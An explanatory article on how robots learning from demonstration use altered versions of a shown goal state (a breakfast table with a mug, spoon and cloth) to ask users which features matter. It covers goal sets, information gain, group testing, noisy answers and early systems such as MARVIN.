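# How Robots Use Altered Goal States to Ask Which Features of a Task Matter

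## What does an example of a finished task leave unsaid?

In robot learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a task by showing it what to do instead of programming each movement. Usually the person performs the task or steers the robot's arm through it, but sometimes they show only the result, such as a laid table, a tray of sorted parts, or a photograph of either. The robot then has to work out which aspects of the result the person wanted and which just happened to be there. One way to find out is to change something in the result, show the person the altered version and ask whether it would still count as success.

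Suppose a woman puts a red mug on the left side of a kitchen table, with its handle to the right, a blue cloth under it and a spoon beside it. She photographs the table and asks a robot to have it ready like this every morning.

Several wishes fit that photograph equally well. She may want any mug on the table. She may want her own mug, which the household knows by its colour. Perhaps she is right-handed and cares which way the handle points, and the mug is red only because that one was clean. Perhaps she wants a mug and a spoon together, for coffee. The cloth may be there to keep a hot mug from marking the wood, in which case a white cloth would do but bare wood would not. Or she may take pictures for a living and want exactly this arrangement, including the blue cloth. Common sense makes the last wish unlikely, and a robot with a good language model can judge that too. Common sense helps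 much less with the handle and the cloth, because households differ.

### Goal states and goal sets

A *goal state* is the arrangement of the world that a person shows as an example of the finished task. A *feature* is one nameable aspect of a state, such as the mug's colour, and a *value* is what the feature is in a particular state, such as red. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses "concept" for feature and "instantiation" for value. A feature is *task-relevant* if changing it can turn success into failure for this user, and *task-irrelevant* if it cannot. Relevance depends on the user because two people can photograph the same table as their goal state and disagree about whether the spoon matters.

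A *variant* is the shown goal with one or more features changed, for example the same table with a green mug. In a *variant query*, the robot shows the person a variant and asks whether it still counts as success. The robot can also ask about a feature by name or ask for another demonstration.

All the states that count as success together form the *goal set*. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, give this an exact form. Describe a state *s* as a list of values, one per feature. Call the shown goal *g*, and give each feature *i* a number *qᵢ* that is 1 if the feature is relevant and 0 if it is not. The goal set is then

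G(g, q) = { s : sᵢ = gᵢ for every feature i with qᵢ = 1 }

In words, a state succeeds if it agrees with the example on every relevant feature, whatever it does elsewhere. The photograph supplies *g* and leaves *q* blank. Suppose the robot tracks six features of the breakfast table: the mug's colour, its place, the direction of its handle, the spoon's place, and the cloth's colour and place. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill in *q*, 63 of them with at least one relevant feature, and the photograph is consistent with every one. (Vélez García and colleagues call *q* a "query", but it is a setting that someone passes to the robot, and it puts no question to anybody.)

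Exact equality is too strict for quantities such as position, since no robot returns a mug to precisely the same spot. Vélez García and colleagues therefore require only that the average squared difference over the relevant features stay under a threshold. The example doesn't specify this threshold either. Even if the mug's position matters, the photograph doesn't show whether "on the left" means within a centimetre or anywhere in the left half.

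Marking features with ones and zeros also simplifies what people want. Someone might accept a blue or a green object but refuse a red one, and Peng and colleagues list this kind of preference as something their method does not capture. And features overlap, so sliding the mug to the right while the spoon stays put changes both the mug's place on the table and its distance from the spoon.

To be safe, a robot could treat every feature as relevant, but then, in the kitchen, it would leave the table bare whenever the red mug in the photograph was in the dishwasher. Vélez García and colleagues trained simulated robots on recorded data and tested them on tasks such as moving cubes. Robots that learned to reproduce the whole state, including the pose of their own arm, succeeded 24.5% of the time on average. Robots that had practised on many different subsets of the state and then received the correct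 subset for the task succeeded 55.0% of the time. In a simple maze, where the state held almost nothing irrelevant, the two kinds of training scored about the same, 47.2% and 47.5%. So the irrelevant features cause the lower success rate, and avoiding it depends on somebody providing the right *q*.

### Why more copies do not settle the matter

More examples don't help the robot when they are all the same. If the woman photographs the same table on ten mornings, with the same mug, spoon and cloth, the robot has ten copies of *g* but still can't determine *q*, because all 64 possibilities fit the tenth photograph as well as they fit the first.

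Repeated examples can show a robot which features matter if the person demonstrating the task picks at random among the options she would accept. Suppose she has four clean mugs of different colours to choose from each morning. If colour did not matter to her, the probability of her picking the red mug three mornings in a row would be 1 in 64, so the robot could reasonably conclude that she cares about red. But people do not choose at random when they teach. They reach for the nearest mug, and if the red mug is the only one in the house, she will use it all three mornings whether or not she cares about colour.

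Examples that differ from each other are more useful, but the differences can be hard to interpret. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The variation might mean that the distance is unimportant, or equally that the person cared about it but could not attend to everything at once. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

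Their mathematical model makes the ambiguity plain. It gives each feature a weight θᵢ, for how much the person cares about it, and a number βᵢ, for how consistently the person attended to it while demonstrating. The probability of a demonstrated movement τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ(τ) is the feature's total value along the movement. Only the product βᵢθᵢ appears. If the person neglected a feature, βᵢ is near zero and every possible θᵢ fits the recorded movements equally well. Neglect and indifference leave identical data. Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is uncertain about and request new demonstrations that take it into account, so their user never judges a variant. The model concerns movements and not finished tables, but the argument carries over: a spoon that turns up in a different place each morning may be a spoon nobody cares about, or one she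 puts down while thinking about the mug.

A changed example avoids this problem because the robot chooses the change. It can produce an example with a green mug, which the woman would never have bothered to photograph. The table below lists whether the shown goal and four variants satisfy each of the six wishes from the start.

| What she wants | Shown goal | Green mug | Handle to the left | No spoon | No cloth |
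|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mug on the table | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Her own red mug | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A mug for her right hand | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mug and spoon for coffee | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wood safe from the hot mug | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Exactly this picture | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every entry in the shown goal's column is "yes", so more copies of that goal add little information. Each variant's column contains both "yes" and "no", so her reply to any variant rules out the rows with the other answer.

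### Pictures of the goal still work

Showing a robot a picture of the result is still a good way to instruct it, and recent models have made it easier. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to real robot arms. (A VLM, or vision-language model, takes in images as well as text.) At each step the model receives the instruction, new camera images and a report on its last move, and chooses the next movement from a small set of tools. Separate software checks whether the arm can reach the requested pose and carries out the movement. Nobody retrained the model for any of the tasks.

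In two tasks, arranging coloured blocks into a T shape and arranging four fruits, the model also received a single overhead picture of the desired layout. It succeeded in all three trials of each. On average, the T took 15.8 minutes and 66.7 decisions, and the fruit took 12.4 minutes and 49.0 decisions.

Three trials are few, since a robot that succeeds half the time would pass all three about one time in eight. Cheng and colleagues give no success counts for these two tasks without the picture. They report that layouts were closer to the target with the picture, but call that comparison preliminary and qualitative.

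*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of telling a simulated robot what to do: a written instruction alone, or the instruction plus a picture of the desired result. An image-editing program made each picture from the robot's current view. Both conditions used the same fixed *policy*, the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. On single steps, the policy succeeded 73.1% of the time with the picture and 59.0% without it. On chains of five steps, it succeeded 30.9% of the time with the picture and 0.2% without it. The policy was designed to use pictures, which may explain some of the gap, but the large difference on long tasks is hard to explain by that alone.

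Chatterjee and colleagues also compared nine picture generators to see what made a goal picture useful. The policy's success correlated strongly with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final place (rank correlations of about 0.9), and only weakly with how much it looked like a photograph (0.25 at most). Pictures with stray changes, such as an extra object or a shifted background, misled the policy. But identifying a change as stray requires already knowing the task, which the written instruction specified here.

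The experimenters filled the same gap in Cheng and colleagues' trials. For the blocks, they instructed the model to match the picture in colour, relative position and spacing. For the fruit, they replaced colour with the identity of each fruit. They therefore wrote a good part of *q* by hand, and the picture provided *g*. They also asked for as close a match as possible in both cases, so the trials could not distinguish an agent that copies well from one that knows what the person wanted.

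On most mornings the difference would not show in the kitchen either, because a faithful copy of the photograph satisfies all six wishes in the table. The difference matters when the robot can't make a faithful copy, because the red mug is dirty or somebody's laptop is on the left side of the breakfast table. The robot must then give something up, and being good at matching pictures does not help it choose what. It could put out a green mug in the right place, wait for the red one, or move the whole setting to the right. Whether each option is reasonable depends on a *q* that the robot does not have.

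### What the user wants and what the policy reacts to

Whether the woman cares if the mug is red is a separate question from whether the robot behaves differently when the mug is another colour. Her preferences would be the same if she owned a different robot, and the robot's response to colour depends on its policy and training, whoever owns it. Researchers use words like "relevant", "sensitive" and "robust" for both, which makes the two questions easy to confuse.

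To measure a policy's sensitivity, researchers change the scene and watch what the robot does. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) run policies through simulated scenes that vary in factors such as camera placement and distance to an object, then estimate which of these factors are associated with success and which with failure. The task's designers define success in advance, and no user takes part.

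Changes that almost nobody would call relevant can greatly affect a robot's performance. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) tested π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on picking up and placing a pepper, a carrot or an eggplant. π0 succeeded in 26 of 30 real-world trials on a clear table, but in only 11 of 30 after the researchers added unrelated objects, which did not change what counted as success. The paper's own policy went from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30 with the same kind of clutter. For a robot like π0, the spoon beside the mug could be enough to cause a failure, whether or not the woman cares about the spoon.

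Her cloth is also a likely cause. The experiments in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) put a single object on a table and varied the surroundings. Changes to the tabletop affected the policy more than changes to the distant background, and when the tablecloth was already new, adding a patterned backdrop made no noticeable difference.

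The opposite mismatch is a policy that ignores something the user cares about, and engineers can produce it on purpose. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) defines a visually robust policy as one whose actions stay roughly the same under task-irrelevant changes and shift under task-relevant ones. The designers count distracting objects and table textures as irrelevant, and the position of the target object as relevant. That split is sensible for most jobs, but if the cloth is there to protect the wood, it treats the user's main concern, the table's surface, as irrelevant.

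The two mismatches need different fixes. If the robot fails when the cloth is white and she does not mind white cloths, engineers should train it on cloths of every colour. If she does mind, the same training would teach the robot to do the wrong thing. Only she can say which case it is, but she can hardly be expected to know how the policy works.

Peng and colleagues built their study around this separation. In their example, which also involves a mug, a factory trains a robot on ceramic and metal mugs, and the robot fails when its owner asks for a glass one. The glass may have caused the failure, but whether glass *should* matter is a separate question, since the owner might think of the glass object as a cup and not want it at all. In the experiment, 20 people watched simulated robots fail and answered separately which feature had caused the failure and whether that feature should matter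 to the goal. The second question was about a feature, not about whether an altered scene would "still count", so it was not a variant query in the strict sense.

When the goal did depend on the changed feature, as in "go to the blue object", participants correctly recognised 79% of the time that a version with a different feature, such as a red object, was not valid for that goal. Their answers also differed reliably between goals that depended on the feature and goals that did not, so they were not simply accepting every change. However, the researchers had assigned the goals, so the 79% measures how well people apply a goal they have been given, and even then about one answer in five was wrong.

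## How much can the robot learn from one yes-or-no answer?

Suppose the woman with the red mug agrees to answer a few yes-or-no variant queries before she leaves for work. She won't look at all 64 pictures, so the robot has to choose which ones to show her. Some variants would teach it a lot and others almost nothing, and it can work out which before she answers any.

### A hidden set of relevant features

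Take a task with *k* features. An unknown set *R* contains the relevant ones, the features with qᵢ = 1 in the goal-set formula. Let *C* be the set of features that a variant changes. The simplest model has one rule:

the variant succeeds if and only if C ∩ R = ∅

Under the goal-set rule, she accepts a table as long as no relevant feature has changed. If she cares only about the mug's colour and the cloth's place, she will accept a table with the handle turned and the spoon moved. She will refuse a table with a green mug, whether or not its handle is turned.

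The rule assumes that any new value of a relevant feature spoils the result, that features act separately, and that she never answers wrongly. Any of these assumptions can fail, but together they make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### What an answer is worth

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the robot is about *R*. If it gives each possible set *r* the probability P(r), the entropy is

H(R) = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

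and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Sixty-four equally likely sets make 6 bits. A robot that already knows *R* has an entropy of 0.

The *expected information gain* of a variant is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it. Write *y* for the robot's probability that she will say yes:

IG(C) = H(R) − [ y · H(R | yes) + (1 − y) · H(R | no) ]

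This simplifies a good deal. Suppose *N* sets are equally likely and a fraction *y* of them predict a yes. After a yes, yN sets remain, and the entropy falls from log₂ N to log₂ yN, a drop of log₂(1/y). After a no, the drop is log₂(1/(1 − y)). Weighting each drop by its probability gives

IG(C) = y log₂(1/y) + (1 − y) log₂(1/(1 − y))

The result also holds when the sets are not equally likely, because the robot divides the probability of every remaining set by *y* after a yes and by 1 − *y* after a no. The gain therefore depends only on *y*. It is largest, at 1 bit, when the robot thinks yes and no are equally likely, and zero when the robot is already sure of the reply.

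A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit of information on average. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, point out that any yes-or-no question amounts to splitting the candidates into two groups and asking which group holds the true one. If a learner can ask any such question, log₂ *N* questions, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that it identifies the true candidate among *N*. A robot that asks only about variants is limited to the splits that some altered table produces.

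Robots that ask in words can learn more from each question, because their questions can have more than two answers. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, use the same gain formula to decide what to ask after an instruction such as "bring me a book". Their robot asks about an attribute instead of showing altered scenes. If it asks whether the person wants the red, orange or white book, and all three are equally likely, the reply provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. When several attributes tie on information gain, the robot picks the one that people remember most easily, based on a survey of 1,200 respondents. In an evaluation that drew on 120 scenes and allowed a single question, it identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*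 (2025) also ranks its questions by the expected drop in entropy over the person's possible goals, and it asks only if the gain outweighs the disruption of interrupting.

### One change or several

To calculate *y*, the robot needs an estimate of how often features matter. Suppose each of the six features of the breakfast table is relevant with probability *p*, independently of the others. She accepts a variant with *c* changes only if all *c* changed features are irrelevant, so y = (1 − p)ᶜ. The table gives the results for two values of *p*.

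| Features changed at once | Chance of yes, p = 0.5 | Gain in bits | Chance of yes, p = 0.1 | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.997 |

With p = 0.5, the best variant is a *single edit*, which changes one feature. The answer to each single edit gives one bit, and the total uncertainty is 6 bits, so the robot needs six questions. No plan can settle all six features in fewer, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit.

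When p = 0.1, the robot learns little by changing one feature at a time. It is already 90% sure that she will accept the green mug, so a yes hardly changes its beliefs. It learns more by changing all six features at once, with a green mug on the right, its handle to the left, the spoon moved, and a white cloth in another place. She will accept this arrangement with probability 0.53, and if she does, the robot learns from one question that none of the six features matters.

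The robot learns more from changing two features than from changing one when (1 − p)² is closer to one half than 1 − p is. They are equally close when (1 − p)² = p, which gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. According to Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, Ungar proved that above this value no procedure needs fewer questions on average than checking the features one by one.

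A household robot would rarely give every feature the same probability of mattering. Suppose it gives the mug's place 0.5, the mug's colour 0.3, the spoon's place 0.2, the handle 0.1, and the cloth's colour and place 0.05 each. The total uncertainty is then about 3.6 bits. The robot could sensibly start by moving the mug and changing nothing else, which would gain 1 bit. The next variant could change the other five features together. The chance of a yes would be 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.45, and the gain would be 0.99 bits. There is therefore a 45% chance that two questions will settle all six features.

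### Blood samples and halving

Mathematicians call this problem *group testing*. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace it to Robert Dorfman's 1943 work on screening US Army conscripts for syphilis. Few men had the disease, so most individual blood tests came back negative and gave doctors little information. Dorfman proposed mixing samples from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and a positive result means that at least one is infected.

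Each feature in the relevance-set model corresponds to a soldier, and each relevant feature to an infected one. Changing a feature is like adding that soldier's blood to the pool. A yes from the woman corresponds to a negative test, because it means the variant has passed.

Changing several features at once saves more questions as the number of features grows. Suppose the robot tracks 16 features and knows that exactly one is relevant, with each equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The robot first changes eight features. If the person rejects the altered goal state, the relevant feature is among those eight, and if they accept it, the feature is among the other eight. The robot then changes four of the remaining candidates, then two, then one, and so identifies the feature in four questions. Changing one feature at a time would take 8.4 questions on average and up to 15 (the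 sixteenth follows by elimination), because the first answer would provide only 0.34 bits on average, compared with 1 bit when eight features change. Four is also the fewest questions that can guarantee the right answer. Aldridge and colleagues show that, for any procedure, the chance of naming the right set of features is at most 2ᵀ divided by the number of possible sets, where *T* is the number of questions. With three questions and 16 possible sets, that chance is at most 8/16, or 50%.

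Halving also works when the robot does not know how many features are relevant. It changes every feature still in doubt, and if she refuses, it keeps halving until it has isolated one relevant feature, then starts again with whatever remains in doubt. For the breakfast table with *p* = 0.1, this takes about three questions on average, which is close to the minimum of 2.8 bits and half the six questions needed when changing one feature at a time. In the worst case, where all six features are relevant, it takes 14 questions. The chance of that is one in a million at *p* = 0.1, but much higher if the robot has underestimated *p*.

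Halving depends on seeing each reply before making the next variant, which is awkward if a variant takes minutes to prepare. If only one feature is relevant, the robot can make all its variants in advance. It numbers the 16 features from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary and makes four variants, where variant *j* changes the eight features whose *j*-th digit is 1. The *j*-th digit of the relevant feature's number is 1 if she refuses variant *j* and 0 if she accepts it, so her four replies identify the feature. But if features 1 (0001) and 2 (0010) are both relevant, the replies give 0011, and the robot wrongly concludes that feature 3 is the relevant one. Aldridge reports that when each feature is relevant with some fixed probability and the tester must choose all the tests in advance, no reliable method needs fewer tests than testing features one by one. So the large savings at p = 0.1 come from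 choosing each variant after seeing the last answer.

Her earlier answers also make some questions uninformative. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines a *region of uncertainty* as the cases that the remaining hypotheses classify differently. Questions outside that region teach the learner nothing. Once the woman has accepted a table with a green mug and a turned handle, a table with only the green mug lies outside it, at least in the simple model. If she has refused to let the mug move, she will refuse every variant with a moved mug. The robot should therefore return features it knows are relevant to their shown values before testing others.

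### When some answers are wrong

People misread pictures, answer in a hurry and change their minds. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in either direction, and the robot starts with even odds on whether the mug's colour matters. It shows her the green mug and she refuses it. If colour matters, she refuses with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule the probability that colour matters is now

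0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The calculation is quicker with odds. Each refusal multiplies the odds that colour matters by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each acceptance divides them by 9. If the errors are independent, two refusals raise even odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. One refusal and one acceptance return the odds to their starting value.

The starting odds matter as much as the answer. If the robot had thought colour only 10% likely to matter, a single refusal would move the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%, so a surprising answer is the one most worth checking. The assumed 10% error rate may also be too low. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants got a similar judgement wrong about one time in five. At that rate, two agreeing answers would bring a robot that started at 50% to only about 93%.

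Errors reduce the information in every answer. Aldridge and colleagues show that if each result flips independently with probability ρ, a pattern they call binary symmetric noise, no scheme can extract more than 1 − h(ρ) bits per test, where h(ρ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ. At a 10% error rate, that limit is 0.53 bits. The breakfast table with p = 0.5 would then need at least 12 questions instead of six, and a robot that asks its six single edits once each has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of getting all six features right. Asking each one three times and taking the majority raises that to 84% but takes 18 questions. Errors also affect halving, since one wrong reply sends the search into the wrong half. With 16 features, all four answers are correct only 66% of the time. The robot can check the result by asking about the single edit of the feature it has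 found, which the person should refuse if the feature is the right one.

All these figures depend on the errors being independent. The easiest way to repeat a question is to show the same picture again, but if the green mug looks blue in that picture, she will misjudge it the same way both times. It is better to test the colour again in a different variant, with another viewpoint or with other cleared features changed as well.

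Errors can also be asymmetric. In what Aldridge and colleagues call dilution noise, each infected sample in a pool goes undetected with probability ϑ, so a pool with ℓ infected samples tests positive with probability 1 − ϑ^ℓ. Applied to variants, this describes a person who may overlook a relevant change but never reports one that isn't there. If she misses each relevant change 20% of the time, she wrongly accepts a table with one relevant change 20% of the time and a table with two 4% of the time. When she refuses a table, something relevant must have changed, so the robot should use its repeat questions on the tables she accepts. She may also reply that she isn't sure, which is the easiest case because the robot knows which answers it is missing and can ask again.

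### An orange mug and a green one

The model treats a feature as either changed or unchanged, so it does not distinguish between one new colour and another. But the woman may accept an orange mug because it goes with her kitchen and refuse a green one. If she refuses either mug, the robot can conclude that colour is relevant, provided that she answers correctly and nothing else has changed, but if she accepts the orange mug, it can conclude only that orange is acceptable.

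If the household owns mugs in eight colours, each of the seven that are not red may be acceptable or not, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules about colour, while the model has two. Group testing offers little help, because a robot can change several features in one picture but cannot show one mug in two colours at once. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (2019) notes that researchers have far fewer results on learning which features matter when features take many values than when they take two.

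The robot can learn more from one answer by choosing the test value well. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that she accepts any colour, a 20% chance that she accepts only warm colours, and a 30% chance that she accepts only red. If she accepts an orange mug, the probability of "any colour" rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If she accepts a green mug, it rises to 100%, because green is acceptable under only one of the three rules. The expected information from asking is 1 bit for the green mug and 0.88 bits for the orange mug. If the robot will generalize from one acceptance to many untested values, it should test a value unlike the example. It can also ask outright whether any colour will do, which is a feature query rather than a variant query. If the green mug is the only clean one, the robot only needs to know whether green is acceptable.

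When values lie on a scale, the robot can use a better method, which is to halve the range with each question. Suppose she accepts the mug anywhere from its shown place up to some boundary, which may be as much as 64 cm away. The robot tries 32 cm, then 16 or 48 depending on her reply, and after six questions it knows the boundary to within a centimetre. Cohn and colleagues use this kind of example to introduce the advantage of choosing one's own questions. To reach an error of ε, a learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as 1/ε if they are random, but only as the logarithm of 1/ε if it can choose them. The method assumes a single boundary. If she would accept the mug on either side of the table but not in the middle, where the newspaper goes, halving can mislead the robot about which positions she accepts, so it would have to try a few widely spaced positions first.

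### Upright or lidded

Now suppose the mug already holds coffee, and she cares that it doesn't spill. The mug must stand upright or have its lid on, and in the shown goal both are true. The robot takes the lid off, and she accepts the result because the mug is upright. It puts the lid back and lays the mug on its side, and she accepts that too because the lid is on. Both features now look irrelevant, so the robot may leave an open mug on its side.

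She answered both questions correctly, but the robot drew the wrong conclusion from her answers. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) distinguishes relevant variables from sensitive ones. A variable is *relevant* if flipping it changes the outcome in at least one arrangement, and *sensitive* at a given arrangement if flipping it there changes the outcome. (This is unrelated to a policy's sensitivity.) Changing one feature of the shown goal tests whether that feature is sensitive there. The lid is relevant but not sensitive at the shown goal, because the upright mug makes it redundant.

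As a safeguard, the robot can ask one more question, about a variant that changes every feature the single edits cleared. In the mug example, this variant would include the open mug on its side, and she would reject it. When a person accepts such a variant, the smaller combinations are safe too, as long as extra changes never fix a spoiled result. Besides saving questions when few features matter, variants with many changes also test combinations that single edits miss.

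Once she has refused such a variant, the robot can find the features responsible by repeatedly halving the differences between it and a case she accepted. A procedure in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) finds one relevant feature this way in at most log₂ *n* questions, rounded up, when the two cases differ in *n* features. If they differ in six features (the mug's colour, place and handle, the spoon's place, whether the mug is upright, and whether it has its lid), the robot needs at most three questions to find one that matters.

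| Question | Features changed | Her answer | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six | no | some combination matters |
| 2 | colour, place, handle | yes | keep these changes |
| 3 | these, plus spoon and upright | yes | only the lid is left, so the lid matters |
| 4 | lid only | yes | the lid matters only in combination |
| 5 | lid, colour, place, handle | yes | keep these changes |
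| 6 | these, plus spoon | yes | only uprightness is left, so it matters |

The robot finds both features with six questions, whereas it would have found neither with six single edits. The procedure differs from ordinary halving only in that the robot leaves accepted changes in place when it moves on. Ordinary halving would restore the first half before testing the second, so the mug would never again be both open and tipped.

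The general form of this problem is *complex group testing*. Pham and Ta (2026), in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, describe it as a model where a single positive item is not enough to trigger a positive test, and only particular combinations of items do. For the robot, a combination is a set of changes that together spoil the result, such as tipping the mug and removing the lid. The relevance-set model is the special case where each combination is a single change.

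Finding larger combinations of features takes more questions. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) gives an adaptive procedure that needs at most about s × ℓ × log₂ t tests when the number of items *t* is large, where *s* is the maximum number of combinations and ℓ is the maximum size of each. For 16 features and a single pair, that formula gives 8, twice as many as for a single relevant feature. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) also notes that the extra generality requires "considerably more tests".

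Even complex group testing assumes that further changes cannot repair a spoiled result, but sometimes they can. Suppose she wants the cloth under the mug to protect the wood, and doesn't care where on the table they are. Moving only the mug or only the cloth spoils the arrangement, but moving both to the same new spot is fine. Here single edits mislead in the opposite direction, because they make both positions look relevant when only the relation between them matters.

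For rules of this kind, the robot has to test features in combination. Bshouty and Costa report that to learn an arbitrary rule on up to *d* features, a learner must ask questions that cover every combination of values for every group of *d* features, which takes at least 2ᵈ questions. With six features, five variants and the shown goal are enough to cover every pair, if the robot changes each feature in three of the five variants and uses a different three for each feature. Any two features then change together in at least one variant, and each changes without the other in at least one more. If the person rejects a variant, the robot still has to find which of the changes caused the rejection, which it can do by halving. Groups of three features need at least eight arrangements, and this minimum doubles with each feature added to the group.

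It is usually easier to correct the list of features. If the robot tracks "the mug is on the cloth" as a feature, it can slide the mug and the cloth across the table together in one variant and take the mug off the cloth in another. The person's answers to those two questions show separately whether the mug's place on the table matters and whether its being on the cloth matters. The relation must already be on the robot's list, though, because none of the formulas above assigns any uncertainty to a missing feature.

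## Can the robot ask by arranging objects itself?

The calculations so far assume that the robot can produce any altered table it might ask about. A robot with an arm could make one by sliding the mug to the right, then call the woman over and ask whether the table is still ready. One of the first programs to build its own test cases had no arm and built only descriptions of objects.

### MARVIN

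Claude Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* traces the idea to psychology. In 1956 Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published *A Study of Thinking*, about how people learn categories. In a strategy they called conservative focussing, a person starts from a case known to belong to the category, changes one attribute and checks whether the result still belongs.

Conservative focussing suits categories whose conditions must all hold together. For either-or categories, Bruner and his colleagues found that people needed at least one example that does not belong. The rule that the coffee mug must be upright or have its lid on defines an either-or category, and changing one feature of the shown goal at a time revealed neither feature. But if the robot starts from an open mug lying on its side, which the woman refuses, she will accept it if the robot either stands it up or puts the lid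 on, so two questions reveal both features.

Sammut's thesis adviser, Brian Cohen, wrote a program called CONFUCIUS, which described an example in logical statements, dropped some of them and showed the trainer the shorter description. The trainer had to know the concept's logical definition to answer correctly. To make answering easier, Sammut's own program, MARVIN, showed the trainer an example instead. *Concept Learning by Experiment* (Sammut, 1981) explains that MARVIN runs a concept's description as if it were a program, and the output describes an object that fits. Sammut and Banerji published the details in a 1986 chapter, *Learning Concepts by Asking Questions*.

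MARVIN starts from one example and gradually broadens its description. Suppose its memory defines "mug colour" as red, orange, green or blue. It can replace "the mug is red" with "the mug has a mug colour", construct a mug that fits the broader rule and ask the trainer whether it belongs to the concept. This mug should not be red, because a red mug would also fit the old rule. If the trainer says yes, MARVIN tries to broaden the rule further; otherwise it narrows the rule and tests again. It stops when any further broadening would include something the trainer rejects.

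One accepted object does not normally prove a rule correct. To solve this, Sammut assumed that MARVIN's memory already held every concept needed to describe the new one, and says that MARVIN could not work without this assumption. Sammut showed that a single test object could then tell a good generalisation from a bad one. If the only possible rules are "red", "warm colours" and "any colour", a yes to a green mug means the rule is "any colour". But suppose the woman wants red or green, because those two mugs came from her mother. If MARVIN has no concept for that pair in memory, it will wrongly conclude from her yes that any colour will do.

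Witten and Krawchuk (1988), in *On Asking the Right Questions*, argued that learning programs could benefit greatly from posing their own test examples, but called the existing programs overly simplistic because they assumed that concepts form a hierarchy. In such a hierarchy, red belongs to the warm colours, which belong to the set of all colours. "Colours that go with the kitchen" may not fit, because it could include some warm colours and some cool ones while excluding others of each.

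### How a robot picks a scene and builds it

In *Active Learning for Teaching a Robot Grounded Relational Symbols* (2013), Kulick, Toussaint and colleagues had a real robot build its own test cases. The robot learns a named property or relation, such as "upright" or "on", by arranging objects and asking a teacher whether the property or relation holds. Nobody defines "on" for the robot in terms of positions and sizes.

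The robot describes each object by four numbers, the three coordinates of its centre and its size. For a pair of objects it also uses the differences in position and size, and the sine of the angle between their main axes. If *x* is the resulting list of numbers, the probability that the relation holds is

P(relation holds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

where *f* is a function that the robot has to learn. Kulick and colleagues represent it with a *Gaussian process*, which keeps a whole range of possible functions and weighs them by how well they fit the teacher's answers. Close to scenes that the teacher has already judged, the possible functions mostly agree. Far from them they spread out, and the predicted probability drifts towards 50%.

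Kulick and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the next scene. The *local criterion* picks the scene whose answer is most uncertain, measured by the entropy υ(x) of the predicted yes or no. The *global criterion* first adds up the uncertainty over all scenes,

Υ = ∫ υ(x) dx

and then picks the scene whose answer should reduce that total the most, averaged over a yes and a no.

Suppose a robot has ten similar scenes, each with a cube partly on another cube, and gives each a 60% chance of a yes. It gives a 50% chance to an eleventh scene that is unlike the others. Under the local criterion, the robot asks about the eleventh scene because its entropy is 1 bit, against 0.97 for each of the others. But if the answer for one of the ten similar scenes would settle all ten, asking about it removes 9.7 bits from the total entropy, compared with 1 bit for the eleventh scene. Under the global criterion,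 the robot therefore asks about one of the ten.

The global criterion takes much more computing than the local one. For every candidate scene, the program has to work out how the model would change after each possible answer, then recompute the uncertainty at a set of reference scenes. On a laptop of the time, a run of 20 questions took about 15 minutes with the global criterion and less than a minute with the local one. The person answering would therefore wait, on average, about 45 seconds per question with the global criterion and less than three with the local one.

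Neither formula accounts for whether a scene is physically possible, so the robot might calculate that it would learn most from a cube hovering above another cube. It also has no general way to work backwards from a list of features to an arrangement that has them. Kulick and colleagues therefore used a physics simulator to generate a large pool of stable arrangements. The robot computes the features of each one, picks the one it would learn most from and reads off where every object should go.

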